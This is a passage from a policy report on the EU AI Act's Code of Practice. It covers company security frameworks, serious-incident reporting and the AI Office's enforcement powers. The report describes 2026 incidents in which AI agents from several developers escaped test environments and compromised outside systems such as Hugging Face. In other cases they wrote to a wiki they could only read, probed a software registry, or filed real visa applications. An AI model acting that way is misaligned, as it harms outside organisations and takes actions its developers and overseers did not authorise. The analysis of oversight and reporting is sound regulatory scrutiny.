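Evidence that the protections worked was scarcer. Amazon scored 50% on that point for verifying some of its measures with formal methods, which are mathematical checks that a system behaves as specified. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored 25% for testing their measures. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described a substantive way for outsiders to verify that their security was sufficient, and both scored 25% for it.

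xAI's zero is striking because the security chapter is the only one it signed, and it published the framework less than three weeks later. But Stelling and colleagues graded documents, and they acknowledge that a company may do more than it discloses, or less than it promises. They also note that their criteria resemble parts of the Code without following it, and they left a closer match to future work. They did not assess Anthropic's compliance framework, and OpenAI had not yet published its governance framework. A low score therefore shows that the public has little reason for confidence in a company's security. The AI Office may have more.

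For the July 2026 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute instead had seven experts grade nine companies in six areas, including the quality of their safety frameworks. The experts used evidence collected up to 3 June, which included answers to a survey. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, provides a second set of grades from the year before enforcement.

| Company | Signed the safety and security chapter | Framework grade, December 2025 | Framework grade, July 2026 |
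|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C+ | C |
| xAI | Yes | D+ | D |
| Mistral AI | Yes | Not graded | F |
| Meta | No | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | No | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | No | F | F |

Signatories' grades did not improve more than other companies' grades, as they should have if signing the Code had pushed companies to write better frameworks. Of the four signatories graded twice, one rose, one stayed level and two fell, while two of the four non-signatories rose and none fell. This is weak evidence, because a one-step change in a grade averaged from seven opinions may be noise. Alibaba's D- also owes more to China's regulations than to any framework, since the company has not published one. Both grades date from after the companies signed, so comparing them would miss any improvement made in the summer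 of 2025.

The grades do not score security separately either. For an earlier round, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) set passages from company frameworks beside the Code's measures, including Commitment 6. This is the right comparison, but the institute used it as evidence for the graders and did not judge compliance. The July edition's general conclusion was that the new frameworks "have weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules on who decides.

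### Protections that came before the Code

Many of the protections that signatories can now cite predate the Code. On 15 October 2024, a month before the first draft, Anthropic published a list of the controls it planned for ASL-3, the security standard it reserved for more dangerous models. Researchers would get tools that worked without direct access to the model weights. Anyone who needed direct access would get it temporarily and with a colleague's approval. The company would also run an insider-threat programme, hire outside teams to simulate attacks, sweep its offices for listening devices and plant fake weights as bait for intruders. It said that many of these measures were already in place.

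Much of this reappears in Appendix 4. Anthropic also planned to check the security of software from its suppliers, whereas the appendix does not cover the supply chain. In May 2025, Anthropic put the standard into effect for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, with measures to protect the weights from non-state attackers. The final Code could not have prompted this decision, because it was published two months later, in July 2025.

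The drafts may have led some companies to start early, since companies knew from December 2024 that the Code might require SL3. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* counted at least 12 companies with safety frameworks, over half of which had announced them that year, while the Code was being drafted. But companies had also promised such frameworks at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, which explains the announcements at least as well. Neither the drafts nor the final text can explain Anthropic's October list.

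The companies also influenced the Code. OpenAI's *A primer on the EU AI Act* describes the company's own practices as having informed "a workable Code of Practice based on industry best practices". OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, published when the company signed, presents the Code as reinforcing measures that OpenAI had pioneered for years. Companies have an interest in saying this, but Stelling and colleagues' earlier comparison of the third draft with published practice supports much of it. If the drafters took a protection from OpenAI or Anthropic, finding it there in 2026 cannot show that the Code worked.

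The commercial motive is harder to date but probably stronger than either of the other two. A company wants to protect its models, and its corporate customers want proof that it can keep their data safe.

### California asks for a similar document

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that the framework must cover both the cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased weights and the use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

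California makes the document public, but according to *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the American advocacy group ARI, its law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. The state would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions. Under the Code, a regulator receives a detailed report with the reasoning behind each company's security, but the public sees very little of it.

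This difference helps in judging which law or code prompted a company's action. When a company publishes a framework around the turn of 2026, California's SB 53 is the likelier cause. Anthropic released its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, days before SB 53 took effect, and presented it as a response to that law, while adding that much of the content had evolved from practices it had followed for years. SB 53 does not seem to require a private account of the Security Goal and how each protection serves it, so if a company first wrote one in 2025 or 2026, that can be attributed to the EU Code.

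Many provisions cannot be separated in this way. In November 2025, METR revised its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) to satisfy both the Code and California's SB 53, marking which passages derive from the Code, which from SB 53 and which from neither. A company can evidently meet most of both sets of rules with one document, which then cannot be attributed to either jurisdiction alone. California's law also followed existing practice to some extent. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the American state bills that became law were the modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice.

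### Changes that can be dated to the Code

OpenAI's governance framework shows the Code's influence most clearly. OpenAI (2026) announced it on 28 May, naming the Californian law and the Code together, and the document also serves as the public summary of the Framework that the Code requires. Its security measures appear under four headings that match those of Appendix 4 almost word for word, including "Hardening interface-access to unreleased model parameters", a phrase too unusual for OpenAI to have arrived at independently.

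The same document names OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the official provider of its systemic-risk models in the EU and makes that subsidiary's board responsible for overseeing the risks for European purposes. OpenAI will consider every six months whether to update the Model Report on its most capable models. If it finds that it has failed to follow the Code, it will draw up a plan to fix this. These provisions have no obvious source in Californian law or commercial practice. OpenAI will also assess the whole framework at least once a year, but it ties that promise to both the Californian law and the Code.

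The Code is also the most likely reason that Anthropic expanded its list of risks. When the company announced its compliance framework in December 2025, the list covered cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI and loss of control. By 23 July 2026, Anthropic had added harmful manipulation, meaning the use of a model to distort what people believe or do on a large scale. The Code requires signatories to assess this risk, and SB 53 does not. Google DeepMind included manipulation in its framework in September 2025, but that was only two months after the Code was published, and its researchers may already have been planning the change.

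These are changes to documents and responsibilities, and the second has nothing to do with security. None of them is a new protection for model weights. No protection that a signatory adopted after July 2025 can be traced, on the public record, to the Code rather than to its customers, its earlier policies or California law.

The paperwork may still be useful. A security team that has to describe every place where the weights are stored may find one it had forgotten, and a board that has to sign off on the risks may ask why an old recommendation is still open. But this is a guess about how companies behave, and it can't be confirmed from the documents.

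The dates loosely fit the expectation that effort would increase towards August 2026. OpenAI published its framework about nine weeks before the AI Office's powers began, and its account of how it complies two days before. But xAI and Google had already published new frameworks in August and September 2025. Publication dates also reflect lawyers' deadlines more than engineers' work, and a company could have bought better hardware at any point in the year.

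The Code may also have stopped companies from weakening what they already did. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all diluted or dropped earlier voluntary pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic argued for SB 53 on the ground that a law keeps commitments from being "abandoned quietly" as competition intensifies. A signatory that relaxes the security in its Framework has to explain the change to the AI Office. If that requirement made even one company keep a protection it would otherwise have cut, the Code worked, even though outsiders could not see the effect.

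### What only the confidential reports could settle

In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the range of insider threats covered by its ASL-3 security standard. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state. Two months later Anthropic signed the Code, which defines insider threats to include senior researchers and senior management, who are among the most sophisticated insiders.

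Anthropic rewrote its whole policy in February 2026, so the exclusion may no longer apply in the same form. But if the company's actual defences only matched its published standard in the summer of 2025, it had to add protections to keep its new commitment. It may instead have already had stronger protection than it was willing to promise, in which case the Code changed only what Anthropic told the regulator. Its Security Goal and first Model Report would show whether it added any protections.

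A related dispute concerns the companies that own the data centres. In *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, an online critic infers that Anthropic counts employees of its computing suppliers as insiders and those suppliers' executives as sophisticated insiders, which would place the executives outside its promise. The critic calls this an extreme stretch of the word "insider", but this reconstruction of the company's position may be wrong. The Code leaves less room to exclude people by reclassifying them, because every Security Goal must cover both insiders and outside criminals.

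OpenAI's report should show whether the company protects weights while a processor is using them or decided that confidential computing was not "appropriate". xAI's report should show whether the company had any real controls to support the single sentence in its framework. The AI Office's files may contain the only systematic description of Mistral's security outside the company.

What these files could show depends on what the companies chose to put in them. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that the Code specifies the points at which providers must disclose something but lets them define what is relevant, so judgements can pass as technical facts. The paper's examples come from safety testing, but the criticism also applies well to the Security Goal, where a company's view that no state is trying to obtain its model can look like a finding. It applies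 less well to the security protections, because Appendix 4 lists the objectives and signatories must justify each departure from a default.

Even a complete Model Report describes only the present, so it can't establish what changed because of the Code. The AI Office would have to ask each company when and why it introduced each protection, then check the answers against purchase orders, access logs or the minutes of whoever approved the spending. It could publish the number of signatories that added a protection after July 2025 and gave the Code as the reason. With only about seven companies involved, competitors might guess which ones were counted, but a thief would learn nothing useful.

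## The security incidents of 2026 and the duty to report them

During 2026, AI models from several large developers got into other organisations' computer systems while working as agents, carrying out tasks in many steps with tools such as a web browser. The incidents tested the signatories' promise to report serious incidents, which they must do to the AI Office. Outsiders can partly check whether signatories keep this promise, because the Commission has sometimes confirmed whether a report arrived.

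### What Commitment 9 requires

Under Commitment 9 of the European Commission's safety and security chapter, signatories track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office and, where relevant, to national authorities. The commitment covers a model's whole life, including development. The deadline for the first report depends on what the model's involvement led to.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report | In the Act's own definition of a serious incident? |
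|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the exfiltration of model weights | 5 days | No |
| A person's death | 10 days | Yes |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days | Yes |

The reporting period starts when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report, although exceptional circumstances can excuse a late one. A breach has a shorter deadline than a death, presumably because quick action can still limit the damage.

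The five-day limit matters most for model weights. The glossary defines exfiltration as "access or transfer" of weights or associated assets from their secure storage, by the model itself or by anyone unauthorised. A company that finds that an intruder accessed its weights should therefore report the incident even if it cannot tell whether the intruder copied them.

The first report covers the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model and its part in them, the signatory's response, and any recommendations to the authorities. The root cause analysis can come later, and must describe the inputs and outputs that led to the incident and any protections that failed or were bypassed. The signatory sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. Suppose a signatory learns on 1 July that its model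 has broken into another firm's servers, and completes its corrective measures on 1 September. If it files its first report on the last permitted day, 6 July, updates are due by 3 and 31 August and the final report by 31 October.

Signatories also have to look for incidents by reviewing press and police reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and by telling users and other outsiders how to report problems to them. A company that did not notice what its own agents were doing therefore has a weaker excuse if people were already discussing it online.

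One of the chapter's recitals states that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". This removes one reason not to report, since a company's lawyers might otherwise treat every report as an admission of fault. The recital does not stop the AI Office from using the facts in a report, so a company with something to hide still has a reason not to file one.

### A narrower definition in the Act

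Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires all providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", whether or not they signed the Code. The law firm network act legal explains this duty in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The article gives no number of days, so a non-signatory such as Meta must judge for itself what counts as undue delay. If Meta spent three weeks establishing what its agents had done before it reported a breach, it could defend the delay as diligence, whereas a signatory would have missed the Code's deadline by more than two weeks.

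The Act's definition of a serious incident is also narrower than the Code's list. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), an AI system's failure or a cybersecurity breach is a serious incident only if it causes, even indirectly, one of the harms marked "yes" in the table. The firm added that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague, and that companies had widely criticised the confusion.

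Official guidance has helped only a little. The European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on serious incidents that September, but it covered high-risk AI systems, a separate category in the Act, and expressly excluded general-purpose models. On 4 November the Commission published a reporting template for general-purpose models. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, the template's fields follow the information that the Code requires. The template is more useful for reporting an incident than for deciding whether it must be reported.

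The difference between the two texts matters most for the theft of weights. Suppose criminals copy the weights of a company's best model. Nobody is hurt, every server keeps running, and the company still has its copy, so it is hard to call this serious harm to property. If the criminals later used the model to kill someone, the theft might count as an indirect cause, but a report would then come too late to help. Under the Code, the company reports the theft itself within five days.

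The chapter's glossary leaves a way around this, because the Act's definitions prevail over any competing interpretation and the Act defines "serious incident". A signatory could argue that the five-day limit applies only to breaches that also cause one of the harms in the Act. On that reading, the line about cybersecurity would do little except shorten the deadline when hacking caused the harm. The drafters can hardly have meant this, and signatories have agreed to interpret the chapter in light of its purpose and the AI Office's guidance. But a company that wanted to avoid reporting a theft could still make the argument.

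### What the models did

In May, thousands of OpenAI's agents posted about 18,000 messages on a wiki used by German software developers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). The agents had permission to read the site but not to write on it. They were apparently collecting tips about the program they were running under.

Also in May, OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online registry where programmers download software. Independent security researchers reported in September that the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit flaws.

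In July, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, the models left the test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026), an article on the legal site Lawfare, describes this as the most prominent incident in the series.

An Anthropic model gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations, also in the summer, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In October, Anthropic disclosed further unintended actions. One model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form, but it found the real form online and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the State Department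 processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised.

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. It also describes another OpenAI case, in which an agent breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

### Who told the AI Office

OpenAI notified the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. In September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that the company had not filed a formal report about the RubyGems incident, but said that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI.

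It is less clear whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. On 7 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. The Brussels Times included this in its story about the wiki, and the consultant Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, took the report to be about the wiki. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face incident but not the wiki one. Euractiv is more likely to be right because it distinguished between the incidents, and Regnier could have meant the earlier report on Hugging Face.

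OpenAI seems to have formally reported one of these three incidents. Euractiv inferred that the company may be reading the duty fairly narrowly, since the Hugging Face incident appeared to be the most serious of the company's known incidents. The researchers published their account of the RubyGems incident on 11 September, so even if OpenAI learned of it only then, the five-day limit for reporting it would have expired on 16 September, two days before Euractiv's article. But the limit applies only if the agents' conduct amounted to a serious breach, which OpenAI's account implicitly denies.

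Constantin reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, although the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. Documents provided voluntarily do not necessarily amount to an incident report. A company that provides documents on request has cooperated, but the regulator can't act in the first five days if it has to learn of the incident from the press.

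Fischer and Presta point out that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public about the Gemini incident, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. The criticism is fair, but it does not establish a breach of Commitment 9, which requires reports to authorities, not to the public. OpenAI also delayed, waiting a month before telling the Australian government and then writing to a general public inbox. It later apologised, admitting that it should have shared preliminary findings before it finished investigating. The Code's first report is meant to prevent this kind of delay by letting a signatory leave gaps and fill them later.

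According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, an analysis by the British research organisation GovAI, the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, victims and government evaluators. GovAI takes this as a sign of important gaps in the mandatory reporting schemes. That inference is reasonable for RubyGems, where outsiders found something the company had not reported. It is weaker for other cases, because a confidential scheme could work well without the public learning anything from it.

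### Which incidents were reportable

Herbosch concluded that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta cite the same article but consider it unclear whether OpenAI had to report the hack. In their view, the Act's definition arguably does not cover the hack, because it did not kill or injure anyone, disrupt critical infrastructure, infringe fundamental rights, or seriously harm property.

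The argument for a duty to report under the Act alone would probably have to rest on harm to property or infringement of fundamental rights. An intrusion that forces a company to rebuild its servers can be expensive, and a court might accept this as serious harm to property. If the company only changes its passwords and checks its logs, the harm looks more like inconvenience. An intruder who reads personal data may cause an infringement of data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. But Fischer and Presta note that most of the reported attacks by AI agents did not expose personal data.

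The Commission has taken a broader view in its guidelines for providers, under which serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. Fischer and Presta stress that the guidelines are not binding, but companies can infer from them how the AI Office will probably apply the duty. A provider that disagrees would have to be willing to defend its reading in court.

For signatories, the case for reporting is stronger, because Measure 9.3 names cyberattacks. It requires only that the involvement of the signatory's model led to the breach, so the victim can be another company. OpenAI's models broke into another company's infrastructure, which fits that description well. If "serious" has its ordinary meaning, the same reasoning should cover the intrusions at three organisations in Anthropic's case and three companies in Google's, unless they were trivial. It would be hard to justify reporting the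 Hugging Face breach but not a comparable one elsewhere.

How the Code applies to the RubyGems incident depends on what the agents did, which is disputed. If they only downloaded public information, there was no breach. If they tried to exploit a flaw and failed, the incident looks more like a "near miss", which the Code defines as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Near misses have no reporting deadline. If the exploit succeeded, the case would be similar to the Hugging Face incident. The researchers' account and OpenAI's reply differ on this, and the AI Office would need the agents' activity logs to decide between them.

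The wiki is the hardest incident to fit into the Act's definition. Hennis went through the listed harms and found none that clearly applied, since a little-used wiki full of agents' messages is far from serious harm to property. The argument is somewhat better under the Code, because the agents got past the site's restrictions, but a regulator would still have to judge the result serious. The case for reporting the 20 visa applications is probably weaker still, at least under the cybersecurity heading, because the form was open to the public.

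Hennis suggests that companies may sometimes report more than they must, because the recital on wrongdoing makes reporting less risky. His example is the wiki, which OpenAI probably did not report, but the idea could also apply to Hugging Face.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers models that are still being tested, as most of the models in these incidents were. Signatories are in a weaker position to argue that it doesn't, because they promised to report incidents "along the entire model lifecycle".

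### Sandboxes and models as insiders

The Code's security commitments mostly concern protecting models from outside threats, rather than the threat that models posed to others in these incidents. Sandboxing is relevant to both problems, but its only stated purpose in Appendix 4 is to reduce the risk that a model copies its own weights out. That purpose does not cover an agent that leaves a test environment and attacks another company while its weights stay where they were.

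The same limit applies to the Code's definition of insider threats. It covers hostile operations by AI models with access to a company's sensitive resources, so it would cover an agent that used its access to steal weights or sabotage training. An agent that vandalises a stranger's website endangers someone outside the company, and the chapter treats that danger mainly as a systemic risk, under cyber offence and loss of control. Signatories have to reduce that risk through safety measures.

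A company should worry about the theft of its model weights when an agent gets out of a sandbox, because at least one barrier did not work as intended and a model that can break into another company's servers may be able to attack its developer's own. How much the risk of theft rises depends on what other barriers remain. If each of the 18,000 messages on the German wiki took up a kilobyte, they totaled 18 megabytes, or about a hundred-thousandth of a two-terabyte set of weights. A limit on outgoing data that would stop a theft of the weights might still have let the messages through. A company can therefore protect its weights well but have poor control over what its agents do online, or the reverse.

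The incidents also affect which attackers a signatory should expect. Hugging Face is an AI company, and another company's agents broke into it without any person ordering the attack. A signatory that revises its Security Goal now would have trouble explaining why rogue agents from other developers are not among its "other expected threat actors". The RubyGems incident points to a weakness in Appendix 4, which does not cover the supply chain. Software registries supply code to many companies, and an agent that tampered with a package could reach every company that installed it, possibly including AI developers, through software they trusted.

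On 31 July, two days before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, senior Commission officials said that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). Under similar provisions already in the Code, signatories monitor their networks for suspicious activity. The Code's suggested methods for spotting problems after release include watching public forums, as Hennis noted. A signatory that used such methods thoroughly might have found the wiki before outsiders published their account.

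### Whether the companies kept their commitments

An escape does not prove that a company broke the Code. The relevant objective is to reduce a risk, and a company can do that properly and still have an accident. Similar incidents at several leading developers suggest that the industry's usual precautions were not good enough.

The number of known incidents is a poor measure of which company is least secure. OpenAI has the most, but that may be because it runs more agents, received more scrutiny from researchers, or disclosed more. A company that investigates itself thoroughly and publishes the results will look worse than one that keeps few logs. OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face incident and allowed METR to investigate. Fischer and Presta also credit Anthropic with a comprehensive report on its own incidents. As GovAI points out, the EU scheme required no independent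 investigation, so OpenAI did more than the scheme required when it allowed METR's.

What the companies did next would be better evidence. A serious incident or near miss can oblige a signatory to reassess its Framework and update its Model Report, even when the incident involved a "similar model" from another developer. After July, Anthropic and Google therefore had reason to check whether the OpenAI incident undermined their own reports. OpenAI had the same reason to check its reports after Anthropic's disclosure. The AI Office can see from the change logs who made revisions and why, but the public cannot.

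OpenAI's report on Hugging Face is the most interesting evidence about the Code's effect. California's rules don't explain the report, because officials there said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI. If Fischer and Presta's doubts about the Act are right, the Act did not clearly require the report either, and the Code's explicit mention of cyberattacks may have prompted it. But OpenAI also disclosed the incident publicly, so it gave up little by telling the AI Office. It had another motive to report, because the hack came days before the AI Office's powers began, as Stan (2026) observed in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Companies also sometimes report without such a prompt. Anthropic told the US government about the visa applications before a White House task force announced that developers must disclose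 incidents immediately.

In mid-September, OpenAI disclosed more cases and announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster, Euractiv reported. This change in practice came within weeks of the start of enforcement, but also only a few days after the researchers' account of RubyGems, so embarrassment explains it at least as well as the Code does.

None of this shows much about whether signatories' weights are safe from theft. No theft from a signatory became publicly known in these months, which is mildly reassuring, but a skilled thief leaves few traces, and a company can't report a theft it hasn't noticed. A signatory that did notice one would report it to the AI Office in confidence.

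## The enforcement powers that began on 2 August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to investigate providers of general-purpose models, order changes and impose fines. Article 88 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 88 Enforcement of the Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, gives the Commission sole power to enforce these providers' duties and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. National authorities can ask the office to act.

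Others can also prompt an investigation. A simple majority of the Act's scientific panel can send the AI Office a formal alert about a model, and the office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers, according to the Future of Life Institute. Companies that build products on a model can complain through a channel described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The Commission also launched a tool for whistleblowers, which is probably the most useful of the three for security because a provider's engineers can see how it stores its weights and its business customers cannot.

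### The steps from dialogue to a fine

| Step | When the Commission can take it | The provider's procedural rights | Does signing the Code matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | At any time | No formal ones | Yes, the talks concentrate on whether the company keeps its commitments |
| Request for information (Article 91) | When it needs documents or answers to assess compliance | A stated legal basis, purpose and deadline | Yes, signatories can expect fewer requests |
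| Model evaluation (Article 92) | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks | Stated reasons and a deadline, and a chance to raise concerns about the chosen experts | Not formally |
| Required measures (Article 93) | When necessary and appropriate, and in some cases only after an evaluation | A right to be heard | Not formally |
| Binding commitments (Article 93) | When the provider offers them in a structured dialogue | The provider chooses what to offer | Not formally |
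| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | When necessary and appropriate | A right to be heard | Not formally |
| Fine (Article 101) | After an intentional or negligent breach, or a failure to cooperate | At least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, access to the file, and review by the Court of Justice | Yes, the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account |

The dialogue in the first row includes the informal talks of the first year, which continue. Articles 91 to 93 add a "structured dialogue", which the AI Office may hold before it requests information, access or measures. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure for evaluations and fines, gives the Commission five years to fine a provider for a breach, and inviting the provider to a structured dialogue restarts that period. Restarts can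 extend it to at most ten years, not counting time spent in court. If a breach continues, the five years begin only when it ends, so a company that has never vetted the engineers with access to its weights cannot avoid a fine by waiting for the period to run out.

The Commission can request the documents that the Act requires and "any additional information that is necessary" to assess compliance, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*. The additional information could include access logs, contracts with data centres or the report of a simulated attack.

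The AI Office has to take only some of these steps in order. It can evaluate a model to check compliance only if the information it requested was insufficient, and only after consulting the AI Board. But the Commission can fine a provider without evaluating its model or ordering any changes, provided it first sends the provider its preliminary findings and lets it respond.

Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can order a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and authorised representatives. Oddly, the same paragraph does not mention Article 55, which contains the security duty. To order better security, the Commission would normally have to evaluate the model first and find "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk". If a provider admitted in writing that it kept no register of the copies of its weights, the Commission could fine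 it for inadequate protection, but might not be able to order it to start a register without first making that finding.

The threat of a fine may be enough to get the register anyway. But the gap makes an intermediate step harder to use for security, and Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid depends on such steps.

Binding commitments are one way around the problem. If a provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, where companies can settle an investigation without a finding that they broke the law. For example, a provider might promise to use confidential computing on all its servers within nine months. The Commission could then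 enforce that specific promise rather than rely on the word "adequate" in Article 55. If the provider broke the promise, the Commission could reopen any proceedings it had closed.

Restricting or recalling a model is a severe step for a company with large European sales, but it does little for security directly. A model withdrawn from the EU market stays on the provider's servers, where a thief can still copy it. An order to do so would work only as pressure on the provider, and it would also hurt European companies that had built products on the model.

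The implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act. CCIA Europe (2026), the European branch of the trade group that called the Code overly prescriptive, argued that the Act grants such powers only over AI systems, the products built on models. It also argued that the draft regulation gave providers no right to be heard. The Commission kept the power, and the final article on interim measures does not mention a hearing.

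CCIA Europe is right that an implementing regulation cannot create powers that the Act lacks. But the Act already lets the Commission restrict a model when "necessary and appropriate", so a court might uphold a temporary restriction. The lack of a hearing looks harder to defend. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* shows that the Act extends the procedural rights in EU product law to providers of general-purpose AI models, and a company could rely on those rights.

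### How large a fine can be

The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| | Provider with a turnover of €40 billion | Provider with a turnover of €200 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3% of turnover | €1.2 billion | €6 million |
| Maximum fine | €1.2 billion | €15 million |
| Maximum as a share of turnover | 3% | 7.5% |

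The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the fixed sum applies, and it is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies.

In *EU AI Act unpacked 11*, the law firm Freshfields interprets "turnover" as that of the whole corporate group. This interpretation could greatly increase the maximum fine, because OpenAI, for one, has named an Irish subsidiary as the official provider of its systemic-risk models in the EU. If such a subsidiary had a turnover of €2 billion and its group had €40 billion, the maximum fine would be €60 million based on the subsidiary's turnover and €1.2 billion based on the group's.

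The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the same maximum penalty, 3% of turnover or €15 million, for supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" as for breaching the Act itself. Christoph gives a lower maximum, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for providers that do not comply with information requests or that deny access to a model, but the Act does not support this. The lower figures appear to come from Article 99(5), which, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* shows, covers false information given to national authorities and to the bodies that certify products. For the provider with a turnover of €40 billion, the difference between the two maximums is €800 million.

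The higher maximum matters for security because the AI Office depends heavily on what providers tell it. Suppose a provider answers a formal request by stating that its register covers every copy of its weights, but nobody has checked a test cluster that holds two more. If the provider was negligent, the Commission can fine it for the incorrect answer, even if nobody stole those copies. A provider's lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they write.

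It is less clear whether this penalty covers a Model Report, which a signatory sends under the Code and not in reply to a request. A company could argue that the words about misleading information apply only to answers under Article 91. The AI Office can avoid this argument by asking for the same information in a formal request, so it has good reason to send requests even to signatories that have already reported a lot.

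The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach when it sets a fine. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Article 101 also mentions periodic penalty payments, which usually accumulate until a company complies, but it sets no rate for them and does not clearly authorise them. Without them, a company that delays may face only a single fine, so delay costs it less than it would if the penalty grew every day.

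The Commission cannot yet impose these fines over models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025, because their providers have until August 2027 to comply. If a company released one model in June 2025 and its successor in October 2025, the Commission can already fine it for poor security on the successor, but not yet for poor security on the older model. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises providers to confirm which of their models have the extra time and to document their reasoning.

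The later deadline for older models probably makes little difference to security. A company is likely to keep old and new weights on similar systems, with the same staff checks and limits on copying, so protecting the new weights also helps protect the old ones. Older models are also usually less valuable to a thief. The later deadline would matter more if a company moved its old weights to cheaper, less secure storage.

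### What an evaluation can reveal about security

An evaluation usually means testing what a model can do, such as whether it can help an attacker break into a bank. This shows how much damage a stolen copy could cause, but not how hard the model would be to steal. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission use evaluations to assess compliance with any of a provider's obligations under the Act, including those on security. But the access it describes is to the model, through APIs (the interfaces that customers' programs use) or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

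The implementing regulation gives those words a broad meaning. Access may extend to the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. An evaluator with an ordinary engineer's account could try to copy a dummy file of weights and see whether anyone noticed. The result would be much better evidence of the provider's security than a policy document. Because the regulation explicitly mentions hosting infrastructure, a provider would have a fairly weak argument that testing its network is not an evaluation of the model.

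Articles 88 to 94 of the AI Act do not give officials a right to enter a data centre, whereas the Digital Services Act expressly lets the Commission inspect the premises of large platforms. The AI Act authorises access only through "technical means and tools", which suggests that "access to the infrastructure" means remote access rather than a visit. Many providers also rent space in data centres owned by other companies, which have no duty under Article 92 to let officials in.

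| Protection | How the AI Office could check it | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on copying weights | A test with an employee's level of access | Routes through systems outside the evaluation |
| Access logs | A request for the logs, or reading them on the hosting systems | Events that the company never recorded |
| Register of copies | A request for the register, compared with the hosting systems | Copies on devices that nobody listed |
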